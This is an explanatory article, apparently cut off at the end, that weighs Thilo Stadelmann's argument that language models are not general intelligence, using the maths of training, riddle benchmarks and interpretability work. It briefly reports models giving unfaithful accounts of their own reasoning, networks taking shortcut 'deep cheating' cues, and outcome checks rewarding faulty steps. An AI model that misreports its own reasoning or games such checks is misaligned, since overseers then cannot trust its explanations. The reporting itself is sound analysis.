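# Thilo Stadelmann on whether large language models amount to general intelligence

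## Who Stadelmann is and how he explains deep learning

Thilo Stadelmann is a computer scientist and professor of artificial intelligence and machine learning at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), where he has directed the Centre for Artificial Intelligence since 2021. He is well known in Switzerland for speaking publicly about large language models, the neural networks behind products like ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. He argues that these systems are useful tools but are not, and will not become, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for a machine with the breadth of human cognitive ability. Most of the argument's premises come from his explanation of how the technology works.

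Stadelmann earned his doctorate at Marburg in 2010 with a thesis on recognising speakers by their voices, and worked on software for the automotive industry before he joined ZHAW in 2013. His group works mainly on pattern recognition, for instance in scanned documents, medical images and factory sensors. His academic website also lists research on world models (internal models of how an environment behaves) and recent papers on how language models work internally and on AI agents that operate a computer.

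He also has a commercial interest in useful language models. In 2023 he and five others founded AlpineAI, which ZHAW describes as the first spin-off of his centre. The company's product, SwissGPT, at first gave businesses access to models such as ChatGPT and the open-source Falcon while keeping their data in Switzerland, according to Greater Zurich Area's *SwissGPT bringing secure AI to companies*. He still sits on the board, and AlpineAI closed a seed financing round in April 2026, according to Kellerhals Carrard's *Deal Ticker* (2026). This interest is most relevant to one half of his message, that organisations can adopt language models profitably and without fear. It gives him no obvious motive to deny that the models will become generally intelligent, although AlpineAI does benefit when its customers see the models as tools.

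His audiences range from company managers to military planners. He is openly Christian and also speaks about AI and human worth in religious settings. Journalists often consult him, and he is the main expert in Swissinfo's *Artificial intelligence in Switzerland*, a preview of 2026. Three texts are better sources for his own wording than any press report. The fullest is his essay *A guide to AI* (January 2025). *How not to fear AI* (2025) is the complete script of his TEDxZHAW talk, and the slides of *Artificial intelligence* (2024) outline the same case. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) later gave a more technical version in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, a journal article aimed chiefly at military readers.

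### A definition without a theory of intelligence

In the essay, Stadelmann defines AI as the field concerned with "the mimicking of intelligent behavior using computers". In the German version, *Wegweiser Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), he writes of producing behaviour that appears intelligent, which emphasises outward appearance even more. In the talk, he says that AI mimics the result of intelligence, by whatever means work.

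Nobody therefore needs a theory of intelligence to do AI, and Stadelmann stresses that the field does not have one. It has a toolbox with two compartments. The first holds methods that search through possible steps or draw logical conclusions from stored facts. IBM's Deep Blue used fast search to beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and navigation systems find routes in a similar way. The second holds machine learning, which engineers use when they cannot write down rules for the behaviour they want but can show examples of it.

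Stadelmann's argument later relies on this definition. He and his colleagues take it to imply that artificial and human intelligence differ, because it refers to simulating intelligent behaviour and not to implementing intelligence. That seems too quick, since a definition can fix what a field is trying to produce, but what goes on inside a system that succeeds is an empirical matter.

### Cats, dogs and a straight line

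Stadelmann's standard example of machine learning is telling cats from dogs in photographs. Every rule about fur or head shape has exceptions, but anyone can collect labelled pictures. He therefore describes the task as finding a function f that takes an image x and returns a label y, which is 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat.

To make this easy to draw, he shrinks each image to two numbers, x₁ and x₂, so that every picture becomes a point in a plane. Dog pictures resemble one another and form a cluster, cat pictures form another, and a straight line can run between the two. The function computes a score,

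θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂,

and answers "dog" if the score is zero or more and "cat" if it is negative. The three values θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters. The computer starts from arbitrary values, compares its answers with the true labels, and adjusts the parameters step by step until the errors over the whole collection are as small as it can make them.

As an example with invented numbers, let θ₀ = −1 and θ₁ = θ₂ = 1, so the score is −1 + x₁ + x₂. A dog picture at (0.8, 0.7) scores 0.5 and a cat picture at (0.2, 0.3) scores −0.5, so both are classified correctly.

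The essay also translates the parameters into the slope and intercept of school algebra, and here it contains a slip. Setting the score to zero and solving for x₂ gives

x₂ = −(θ₁/θ₂)x₁ − θ₀/θ₂,

so the slope is −θ₁/θ₂ and the intercept is −θ₀/θ₂. Both minus signs are missing in the essay, and the numbering of the inputs shifts between formulas. With the numbers above, the correct line is x₂ = 1 − x₁, which passes between the two animals. Without the minus signs it would be x₂ = x₁ − 1, and the cat would land on the dog's side. Nothing in his argument depends on this, but a reader who works through the example will stumble over it.

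A function that jumps from −1 to 1 is also hard to train, because a small change to a parameter usually changes no labels and so doesn't show which direction is better. The function also returns no probabilities, whereas in *How not to fear AI* he says that the trained function gives p(y | x₁, x₂), the probability of the category given the two features. The usual way to turn a score s into a probability is the logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), whose value is always between 0 and 1. The dog's score of 0.5 becomes a probability of about 0.62 for "dog". The cat's score of −0.5 becomes about 0.38 for "dog", and hence 0.62 for "cat".

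### Maximum likelihood

Using probabilities, the computer can compare parameter settings more finely than by counting mistakes. Under the maximum likelihood rule, it should prefer the setting that makes the labels in the training data most probable. In the example, the model gives each true label a probability of 0.62, so the probability of both together is 0.62 × 0.62, or about 0.39, which the computer tries to raise. Stadelmann draws a second line in his figure that would separate the animals equally well. The computer can choose between two such lines by comparing their likelihoods, even though they make the same number of errors.

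To find out how to change the parameters, the computer uses the chain rule of differentiation, which he mentions in the talk as something everyone met at school. A parameter changes the score, the score changes the probability, and multiplying the two rates of change gives the effect of the parameter on the probability. For the logistic function (and taking the logarithm of the likelihood, which has its peak in the same place) the result is short. Each image adds (t − p)x₁ to the change in θ₁, where t is 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, and p is the current probability of "dog". The dog contributes 0.38 × 0.8 and the cat −0.38 × 0.2, so θ₁ rises by about 0.23. By the same sum θ₂ rises by about 0.15, while θ₀ stays put because the two contributions cancel. One such step, at full size, has this effect:

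| Picture | Score before | p("dog") before | Score after | p("dog") after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog (0.8, 0.7) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Cat (0.2, 0.3) | −0.50 | 0.38 | −0.41 | 0.40 |

The joint probability of the true labels rises from 0.39 to 0.41. The cat's result gets slightly worse, because a step that improves the total can still worsen individual cases. Real training repeats this step millions of times, usually on small batches of examples.

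### From the line to the neural network

Real photographs have far more than two numbers, and no straight line separates them by species. Deep learning replaces the line with a neural network, whose boundary can take almost any shape. For a longer introduction, the essay refers readers to *Assessing Deep Learning* (Segessenmann, Stadelmann and colleagues, 2023), which uses the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. The network takes in the 784 grey values of a 28-by-28-pixel image and returns ten numbers, one probability per digit. Layers of simple units connect the input to the output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, much like the cat-and-dog score, and applies a non-linear function to it. Without that function, all the layers together would amount to one weighted sum, and the boundary would be straight again.

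The universal approximation theorem shows that a network with enough units can approximate practically any relation between inputs and outputs. One hidden layer is enough in theory, but many layers work much better in practice, and Segessenmann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has satisfactorily explained why.

The theorem is about what a network can represent, and training may still fail to find that representation. Stadelmann has seen this in his own research. In a footnote to the essay, he recalls an expectation he shared in papers from 2009 and 2018, that moderately better machine learning would make voice recognition much more human-like. A closer analysis, published in 2024, showed that the networks "cheated". They could have modelled longer patterns in speech, but the learning algorithm found an easier way to get the right answer.

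Models also have difficulty with inputs unlike their training examples. Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate this with a curve fitted to eleven slightly inaccurate points from the parabola y = x². Where the points lie close together, the curve follows the parabola well. In a wide gap it drifts away, and a very flexible network could zigzag there. The model still returns a value in the gap, with no sign that the value is unreliable. Developers therefore hold back part of their data and measure the model's error on it, but this error is a good guide only if later inputs resemble the data they collected.

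Average accuracy can also mislead when a task needs many predictions in a row. In an inspection system from the same article, the model classifies 95% of image patches correctly, but an item may have 30 patches. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in a 30-patch item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 78.5%.

### The language model as a probability function

A language model fits the same scheme, with text as input and its continuation as output. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *How not to fear AI* he writes the model as the probability of the next token given the earlier ones,

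p(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₂, …),

where the list of earlier tokens reaches back as far as the context window allows. That window can hold up to millions of words, he says, and the function needs billions of parameters and an internet's worth of text. Nobody has to label that text, because each passage already contains the right answer: the token that actually came next. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. Where the cat-and-dog function returns one probability, the network here returns one for every token in its vocabulary.

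To see what maximum likelihood means here, suppose a phrase occurs 100 times in the training text, followed 60 times by "mat" and 40 times by "sofa". If p is the model's probability for "mat", the likelihood of those continuations is p⁶⁰(1 − p)⁴⁰, which is largest at p = 0.6. Training by itself therefore reproduces the observed frequencies. This is why Stadelmann says that a language model produces what is plausible, not necessarily what is true, a point important for his later argument. Most long passages occur only once, however, so a table of frequencies would be useless. The model has to generalize from other passages, through parameters that all of them share.

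In the essay he says that ChatGPT predicts the most probable next word, which is a simplification. The network calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a separate procedure picks one, often partly at random. The system adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation. The parameters do not change during this process. Stadelmann and colleagues point out that developers fix them before release, and say they know of no widely used language model that keeps learning afterwards.

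### Training after next-token prediction

Next-token prediction on raw text is only the first stage of building a chatbot, and Stadelmann says little about the rest. An appendix slide in his 2024 talk has the label "Learning from Human Feedback" beside the explanation of next-word prediction. Segessenmann and colleagues mention that chatbots had recently begun to use reinforcement learning (training by reward), but they leave it aside because supervised learning accounted for most of the successes up to then. That was a reasonable choice for an introduction in 2023, but the omission has become more significant since.

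After the first stage of training, a model continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. Developers next train it on examples of good answers. This step still uses maximum likelihood, but on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. The next step uses human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and a second network learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. The logistic function again converts scores into probabilities. If answer A scores 0.5 higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 0.62. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model.

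For problems with checkable answers, a program can replace the human judges. Suppose the task is 17 × 24 and the model writes eight attempts, three of which arrive at 408. Training makes the tokens in those three attempts more probable and the tokens in the others less probable. The same method works for code, where the program checks whether the code passes its tests. This training produced the reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

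His formula remains correct at every stage, since the finished model still computes the probability of the next token from the earlier ones. But maximum likelihood describes only the training on raw text and example answers. After that, the probabilities also reflect which answers people preferred and which passed a check, so they no longer estimate how a human text would continue. Training with checks is limited because many tasks have none, and a check of only the final result also rewards attempts that reached it by faulty steps.

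## Whether a language model understands or reasons

Stadelmann gives three reasons for his view that language models do not understand what they write. He says that a model learns what is plausible but has no concept of truth, that it has no circuits for correct logic because it answers at once, and that it learns correlations rather than causes. Each claim could be true without the others, and some fit what models did in 2025 and 2026 much better than the rest.

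The first two claims go back to a talk Stadelmann gave in Berlin in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The slides, *Die Macht der künstlichen Intelligenz* (Stadelmann, 2023), list three fundamental limits and a "working principle" for each: models hallucinate and have no concept of facts or truth because they interpolate, they have no circuits for correct logic because they answer immediately, and they are hard to bind to rules because they sample statistically. He adds that developers treat all three "externally", through plug-ins (outside programs that the model can call) and alignment (training a model to behave as intended). One slide overlays the list with a fluent English biography of Stadelmann, apparently to demonstrate the first limit. The biography wrongly places his doctorate in Stuttgart instead of Marburg.

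Stadelmann makes the claim about causes in his 2025 TEDx talk, *How not to fear AI*, where he also illustrates the whole argument with an example.

### The surgeon riddle

In the original riddle, a boy and his father have a car accident, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is "my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother, which people miss if they assume that surgeons are men. In *How not to fear AI*, Stadelmann describes giving one of the leading "so-called 'reasoning' models" a version with the puzzle removed, in which a surgeon "who is the boy's father" says the same words. He asked who the surgeon was to the boy. The model computed for ten seconds, then replied that the surgeon was the boy's mother and that the riddle plays on the assumption that a surgeon is male.

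He calls the answer "profoundly stupid" and attributes it to the training data. The web is full of versions of the original riddle, so the model has learned that a male answer to any question of this form is extremely improbable. He expects such mistakes from any system built by machine learning at scale, and says researchers have no other principles for building such systems, now or on the horizon. He says individual examples will come and go, but limitations of this kind "will stay with us also with GPT 5, 6, 7".

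Stadelmann does not name the model and reports only one answer, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. He also treats the model's remark about male surgeons as evidence of why it went wrong. But if, as he holds, a model produces only plausible text, then its explanation of its own mistake is only plausible text too, and his hypothesis about the training data needs other support.

In *Warum man KI nicht fürchten muss*, a report for the magazine Technik und Wissen, Albisser describes models like GPT-4 as "stochastic parrots", a well-known phrase for systems that string words together without regard to meaning. The magazine credits Stadelmann as the source of its text, but neither the phrase nor GPT-4 appears in the script of his talk.

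### Altered riddles on newer models

A study published in July 2025 by Shelly Soffer and colleagues found errors like the one in his anecdote. The researchers gave commercial models altered puzzles and altered cases from medical ethics. One was the surgeon riddle with the father named as the surgeon, and some models still answered "mother", according to Mount Sinai, the hospital group behind the study. In another case, many models recommended overriding the parents' refusal of a blood transfusion for their child, although in the altered version the parents had agreed to it. The researchers ran each question ten times on seven models, according to a passage of the paper quoted by Mind Matters (2025).

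A larger experiment tests Stadelmann's explanation as well as his example. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the plain answer became the right one. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday (his horse is called Sunday). In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. The researchers gave all 60 questions to nine models, ten times each, and a smaller selection to each of 100 people. On average, the models got 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered versions right, while people did better on the altered versions than on the originals.

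| | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Originals recited almost word for word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |

For the last column, the researchers showed each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more often it solved that riddle and the more often it failed the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer to the altered version by 0.76, which would lower a model's accuracy from 50% to about 43%. This result is much better evidence for Stadelmann's explanation than the model's comment on itself.

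The riddle results do not support his stronger statement that the mistake is natural for any system built this way. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised the same number of riddles, but Claude fell for most of the altered versions and Gemini for few. Google's earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro got fewer than half of the altered versions right. As far as anyone outside Google can tell, the improvement did not require a new principle beyond machine learning at scale.

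Fascendini and colleagues also ran every model without its thinking mode, which is an important omission, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They therefore measured how models answer immediately, whereas Stadelmann's model had ten seconds. A few of the expected answers are also debatable (only 25 December is accepted as the end of Christmas), though the same answer key applied to people.

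Other collections of trick questions show the same unevenness. In *BrainBench* (2026), all eight Claude and GPT models tested always solved ten of the 100 questions and never solved three others. Some questions in these two groups belong to the same category, so the type of trap does not predict the result well. The benchmark has no human comparison group. In medicine, *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes models that stick to familiar patterns when a case departs from the textbook form. The paper calls this the Einstellung effect, a term psychologists coined for people who keep using a practised method after the problem has changed. Because people make this mistake too, as they do with the original surgeon riddle, it is poor evidence that a system has no understanding at all.

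### The speaker-recognition study

On this point, Stadelmann cites his own group's study of voice recognition, which appeared in a journal in 2024. In that study, *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Speaker Recognition Do Not Learn Supra-Segmental Temporal Features*, Neururer, Dellwo and Stadelmann (2023) asked whether networks that recognise speakers use the rhythm and melody of speech, or only the sound of the voice at each instant. Stadelmann concludes from the study that learning algorithms greedily take a path of least resistance instead of building up understanding as people do.

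The researchers cut studio recordings of 630 speakers into very short frames and shuffled the frames at random. This preserves the sound within each frame but destroys everything that depends on the order of the frames. A network that relies on rhythm should therefore do clearly worse when it is both trained and tested on shuffled speech. The researchers measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a system rejects true speakers as often as it accepts false ones.

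A recurrent network, a type designed for sequences, had an error of 3.53% with normal speech and 3.54% with shuffled speech. Stadelmann and others had presented this network in 2018 as capturing temporal features. A simpler convolutional network had a slightly lower error with shuffled speech (5.78%) than with normal speech (6.38%). A crude model that only averaged each speaker's sound spectrum beat the convolutional network. The paper calls this reliance on the easier cue "deep cheating".

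The researchers then tried harder data, more than a million recordings with background noise and overlapping speech. Here order mattered. The best network had an error of 2.4% on normal speech and at least 6.6% when it was trained and tested on shuffled speech. When they instead removed most of the differences in timbre from the studio recordings, the networks made only limited use of rhythm. The study therefore supports the conclusion that a network tends to learn the easiest features that solve its task, and that a harder task can force it to learn others. Neururer and colleagues suggest that longer training might help, as might the architecture and large-scale pre-training behind language models. Their results do not prove that language models have the same weakness to the same degree.

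### What the training objective leaves open

The study also illustrates the main objection to Stadelmann's reasoning. He infers what a model can have learned from how it is trained, which is to predict the next token by maximum likelihood. But a training objective determines which outputs score well and leaves open how a network computes them. The networks in the study had the same objective on both sets of recordings, to tell speakers apart, yet they came to use different information.

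The objection applies to truth as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 passages mention some fact, 60 in internet forums and 40 in textbooks, and that 57 of the forum passages and 3 of the textbook passages repeat the same misconception. A model that ignores the source will give the misconception a probability of 60% everywhere. A model that has learned to distinguish the sources will give it 95% in a forum and 7.5% in a textbook, and its likelihood will be much higher. Maximum likelihood training therefore favors a model that tracks which kinds of text are reliable. Whether a given model has learned to do this depends on its internal workings.

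Interpretability researchers try to answer such questions by tracing a network's internal computations. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 for the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, a pattern of activity representing Texas appeared before it produced the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The model also used a direct association between Dallas and Austin, but that can't explain the change. The model had combined two facts through an intermediate step that it never wrote down.

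The same team found patterns that respond to familiar names and suppress the model's default tendency to decline a question. Manipulating this mechanism made the model invent facts about an unfamiliar person. A signal that a name is familiar is far less than a concept of truth, but it is information about the model's own knowledge, and it affects whether the model answers. The team also found that the model described adding two numbers by the school method of carrying the one, when internally it had used a different method. This is another reason not to trust a model's explanation of why it called a father a mother. The team's method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it can refute the claim that models contain nothing but surface association, but it can't show how much of a model's work goes beyond that.

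### Logic and the immediate answer

The claim about logic had a good technical basis in April 2023. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces a token. If it has to answer immediately, it can do only as many successive steps of calculation as those layers allow. A reasoning model gets around this limit by writing down intermediate results, which lets it use the same layers repeatedly. To calculate 17 × 24, it can write 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then add the two, with each result becoming input for the next step.

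Training changed at the same time. At a Science Media Center Germany press briefing in August 2026 (*Große Sprachmodelle*, 2026), the Tübingen researcher Jonas Geiping credited reinforcement learning with the past two years' breakthrough in mathematics. He said that models that could not do mathematics before had reached a very good understanding at university level. In June 2026, the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in a test called First Proof, according to Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026).

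Three months later OpenAI published a machine-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It shows that a smooth outside force can make the speeds in the equations grow without limit. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute over where the idea came from does not affect whether the proof is valid, because a program checks every step of such a proof and rejects any wrong one, however plausible it sounds.

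Stadelmann could reply, with some justification, that the logic is in the checker, which is what he meant by treating a limit externally. A checker can turn a fairly reliable reasoner into an extremely reliable one. A model that gets each step of a 1,000-step proof right 99% of the time, independently, will write the whole proof without a mistake about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004). If a program checks each step and the model retries after a failure, the model needs only about 1,010 steps in all.

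But the checker only tests steps. It would keep rejecting random plausible text, so the model has to supply steps that are valid and also advance the proof. Mathematicians who use proof checkers are in the same position, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. It remains true that a language model has no built-in component that guarantees valid inference, but this doesn't show that models do not reason.

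### Correlation and causation

Stadelmann writes a trained model as a conditional probability, p(y | x), and such a function alone does not tell anyone what would happen if they changed x. Suppose a hospital gives a drug mainly to its severe cases, with these invented results:

| Patients who recovered | With the drug | Without the drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
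| Severe cases | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

The drug helps in both severity groups, but patients who took it recovered less often overall. A model given only who took the drug will correctly predict a 50% recovery rate for those who took it and 70% for those who did not. A doctor who interpreted these figures as the drug's effect would stop prescribing it. If the data do not record severity, more data of the same kind will not correct the mistake. The claim is right as a statement about passive observation.

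However, language models learn from more than passive observation. Their training text includes reports of clinical trials, repair manuals and records of software failures, in which people describe what happened after they changed something. A model that predicts such text well has to learn some facts about causes, even if only second-hand. Reinforcement learning goes further when a model writes code, runs it and receives a reward that depends on the result, because the model then acts and observes the consequences, something the hospital table doesn't record.

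None of the riddle tests isolates knowledge of causes, so they do little to settle this question. Stadelmann does not think the limit is permanent for machines. In his essay he says it is conceivable that new learning methods, informed by neuroscience, will produce world models that represent their environment "less purely statistically and more in terms of cause and effect". He adds that this would happen without AGI. He therefore disagrees with more optimistic researchers partly about whether current training methods have already begun to produce such models. He offers a general argument on that question but no measurements.

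### Truth and reliability

The claim about truth is strongest as a claim about reliability. The most recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in which Google researchers looked for easy questions that models get wrong. They mention the Navier–Stokes work as an example of what models can now do, then give 18 models tasks such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, or naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Their 544 questions come in families of four, each with one original and three close variants.

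On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to succeed consistently across a family of questions, they averaged 85.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. The weakest of 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored 18.6%.

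Most of the drop from about 97% to 86% is arithmetic, because a model that gets each question right 97% of the time, independently, gets four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The drop still matters, since people who rely on a model ask it more than one question. The exam is also limited as evidence about language, because the researchers chose questions on which a failure would surprise people, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Extra reasoning time helped far more on text than on pictures.

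Stadelmann's prediction about "GPT 5, 6, 7" has partly come true. GPT-5.4 failed most of the altered riddles when it had to answer immediately, and GPT-6.2 still makes some elementary mistakes. But the error rate falls steeply from one model to the next, and falls further when a model has time to work through the problem. This looks more like a weakness that developers are reducing than the persistent, fundamental limitation he predicted.

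The third limit on Stadelmann's Berlin slides, that models are hard to bind to rules, has held up better than the one about logic. At the August briefing recorded by Science Media Center Germany, Geiping contrasted real models with the science-fiction idea of a machine that obeys three laws exactly. He said developers train a model on many situations and hope that the behaviour carries over to new ones, so the model does not follow a strict rule. Anne Lauscher, a professor in Hamburg, added that alignment breaks down on unfamiliar requests, such as those in other languages, and that providers therefore surround the model with filters and other safeguards. This is close to what Stadelmann meant by external treatment in 2023.

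None of this evidence can establish that a language model has "no concept of truth". A model can represent which sources are reliable and which names it has information about, and training against a checker rewards correct answers. But there is no guarantee that a particular sentence it writes is true, and readers can't tell from its fluency whether it is. Stadelmann makes the claim more modestly in his talk, where he says that a statistical model will be very useful on average but that "in any individual case, it may be wrong". That is correct, although it is equally true of a human expert, and how much it matters depends on the error rate and on whether someone can check the answer.

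## Why he says language models are not general intelligence

Stadelmann's case against AGI in *How not to fear AI* has four premises, and the weaknesses of language models are only one of them:

1. AI imitates selected parts of human behaviour, by means quite different from human intelligence.
2. Those means have fundamental limits, such as the lack of a concept of truth.
3. Larger models trained on more data will have the same limits.
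4. Researchers have no other principles for building such systems, and none are in sight.

Stadelmann concludes that the future of this technology is not "Artificial General Intelligence, whatever this means precisely". The surgeon riddle and the later evidence on reasoning bear mostly on his second and third premises. But even all four premises together show only that the method has limits, not that it can't have the breadth of human ability. Stadelmann uses a comparison to argue for that further claim.

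### The DJ and the musician

Stadelmann compares AI to a DJ, who simulates some aspects of making music very well but whose method "by design is not general", because turntables and remixing can't cover some genres, techniques and settings. AI likewise simulates only certain aspects of human behaviour, by "cleverly interpolating between pre-recorded behaviour samples". A DJ may fill a hall that a violinist can't, but buying more records will never turn a DJ into a violinist. Similarly, he thinks more training data will not turn a language model into a general intelligence.

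The comparison with a DJ is persuasive because a DJ recombines large pieces of music. A composer with a sampler that holds single notes from every instrument can make a huge variety of music, including music nobody has ever played. A language model is closer to the sampler, because it combines tokens, and any text a person could write is a sequence of tokens. The model is limited by which sequences it makes probable, and that depends on what it has learned.

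"Interpolating" also has an exact meaning, handling inputs within the range of the training data, which fits language models badly. With one feature, a new example falls between the smallest and largest of n random training examples with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), or 99.8% for 1,000 examples. With 1,000 independent features, the chance that it falls within the range on all of them is about 13.5%, and with 10,000 it is about two in a billion. The features of real text are far from independent, so the true figures are less extreme. Still, a model that handles new inputs well is often doing more than interpolating between old ones. If Stadelmann only means that a model relies on patterns in its data, he is right, but this doesn't show how widely those patterns apply.

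Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas holds nearly the opposite view of generality. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. He considers the first large language models general, even though they were barely articulate, because people could ask them to do an open-ended set of things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, objects in the same article that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. His objection is about how efficiently models learn, and a model that learns inefficiently can still be broad.

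### A definition by abilities

Stadelmann's aside about the meaning of AGI is fair. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI and the new model GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. But someone who predicts that a technology will never become AGI needs a definition just as much.

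Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed definition based on abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human cognition, adapt the tests psychologists use on people, and make each ability worth 10 of the 100 points.

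| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

By this measure, Stadelmann was right about the models of 2025. The zero for memory storage reflects the fixed parameters of a released model, and the unchanged score for retrieval, which includes avoiding invented facts, fits his complaint about truth. The results fit his third premise, that models remix old samples, less well. The largest gain, from 0 to 7, was in on-the-spot reasoning, which the researchers define as solving novel problems that learned habits alone can't solve. If models only remixed old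 samples, this ability should have been the hardest for them to gain.

The total depends heavily on weighting the abilities equally. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. If they had scored each system by its weakest ability, both models would have got zero. They also warn that a system with 90 points but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

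*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to define AGI, makes a more basic criticism. It credits the approach with a precise human comparison group, but objects that the approach leaves open whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. It is similarly unclear whether the software around a model should count. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system explores unfamiliar environments without instructions and has to work out the goal and how things behave. AGI Society reports that the model scored 99.9% when an adapter preserved its reasoning between requests. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call such an adapter a "contortion" that makes up for missing memory, while a user would see a system that solves the problems.

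Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, which is hard to describe as remixing. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Researchers also object that Astra's record scores are due in large part to heavy prompt optimisation, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

### Does the mechanism matter?

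In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue from the abilities of current language models that they already are AGI. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that people infer understanding in others from behaviour, without looking inside their heads. The four scholars want the same standard for machines. They require neither perfection, which no human could achieve, nor a human way of thinking. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they distinguish conversation, expert performance and revolutionary discovery as levels of evidence, and hold that models have reached the first two.

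Alfredo Vannacci's reply, *AI and the human mind* (2026), is close to Stadelmann's position. He says that people and language models are not equally mysterious black boxes, because engineers built the models and know the principle behind them, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. In his view, this principle is enough to explain the models' behaviour without appealing to intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

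But no machine could provide such evidence, because every machine does what its mechanism makes it do. If neuroscientists fully explained the brain, the same standard would rule out human intelligence too. And the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that we can't infer what a trained network computes from its training objective.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better objection in the comments on Daily Nous. A large enough look-up table could give the right answer to every typed question, and nobody would call the table intelligent, so behaviour can't be the only criterion for intelligence. This seems right as a conceptual point, but it matters less for actual systems. A table for every possible message of 100 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, would need about 10⁴⁷⁰ entries, and the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that answers well over such a range has to compute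 its answers in a way that needs far less storage. Maudlin replies by citing language models as proof that an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, but whether they are unintelligent is the point in dispute.

Stadelmann needs to choose between these two kinds of definition. If AGI means a certain breadth of ability, working differently from humans doesn't make a system narrower. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by a method no human could use, and it was narrow because its designers gave it only chess. Stadelmann therefore needs separate evidence that language models are narrow too. If AGI means intelligence that works as ours does, his conclusion nearly follows from the first premise alone, and no future test result could refute it. But then it isn't reassuring about jobs or safety, which depend on what systems can do.

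His case would be easier to test as a claim about generality. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose to stop asking whether a model is intelligent and to measure its expected performance,

E(M) = Σ Q(t) · f(M, t),

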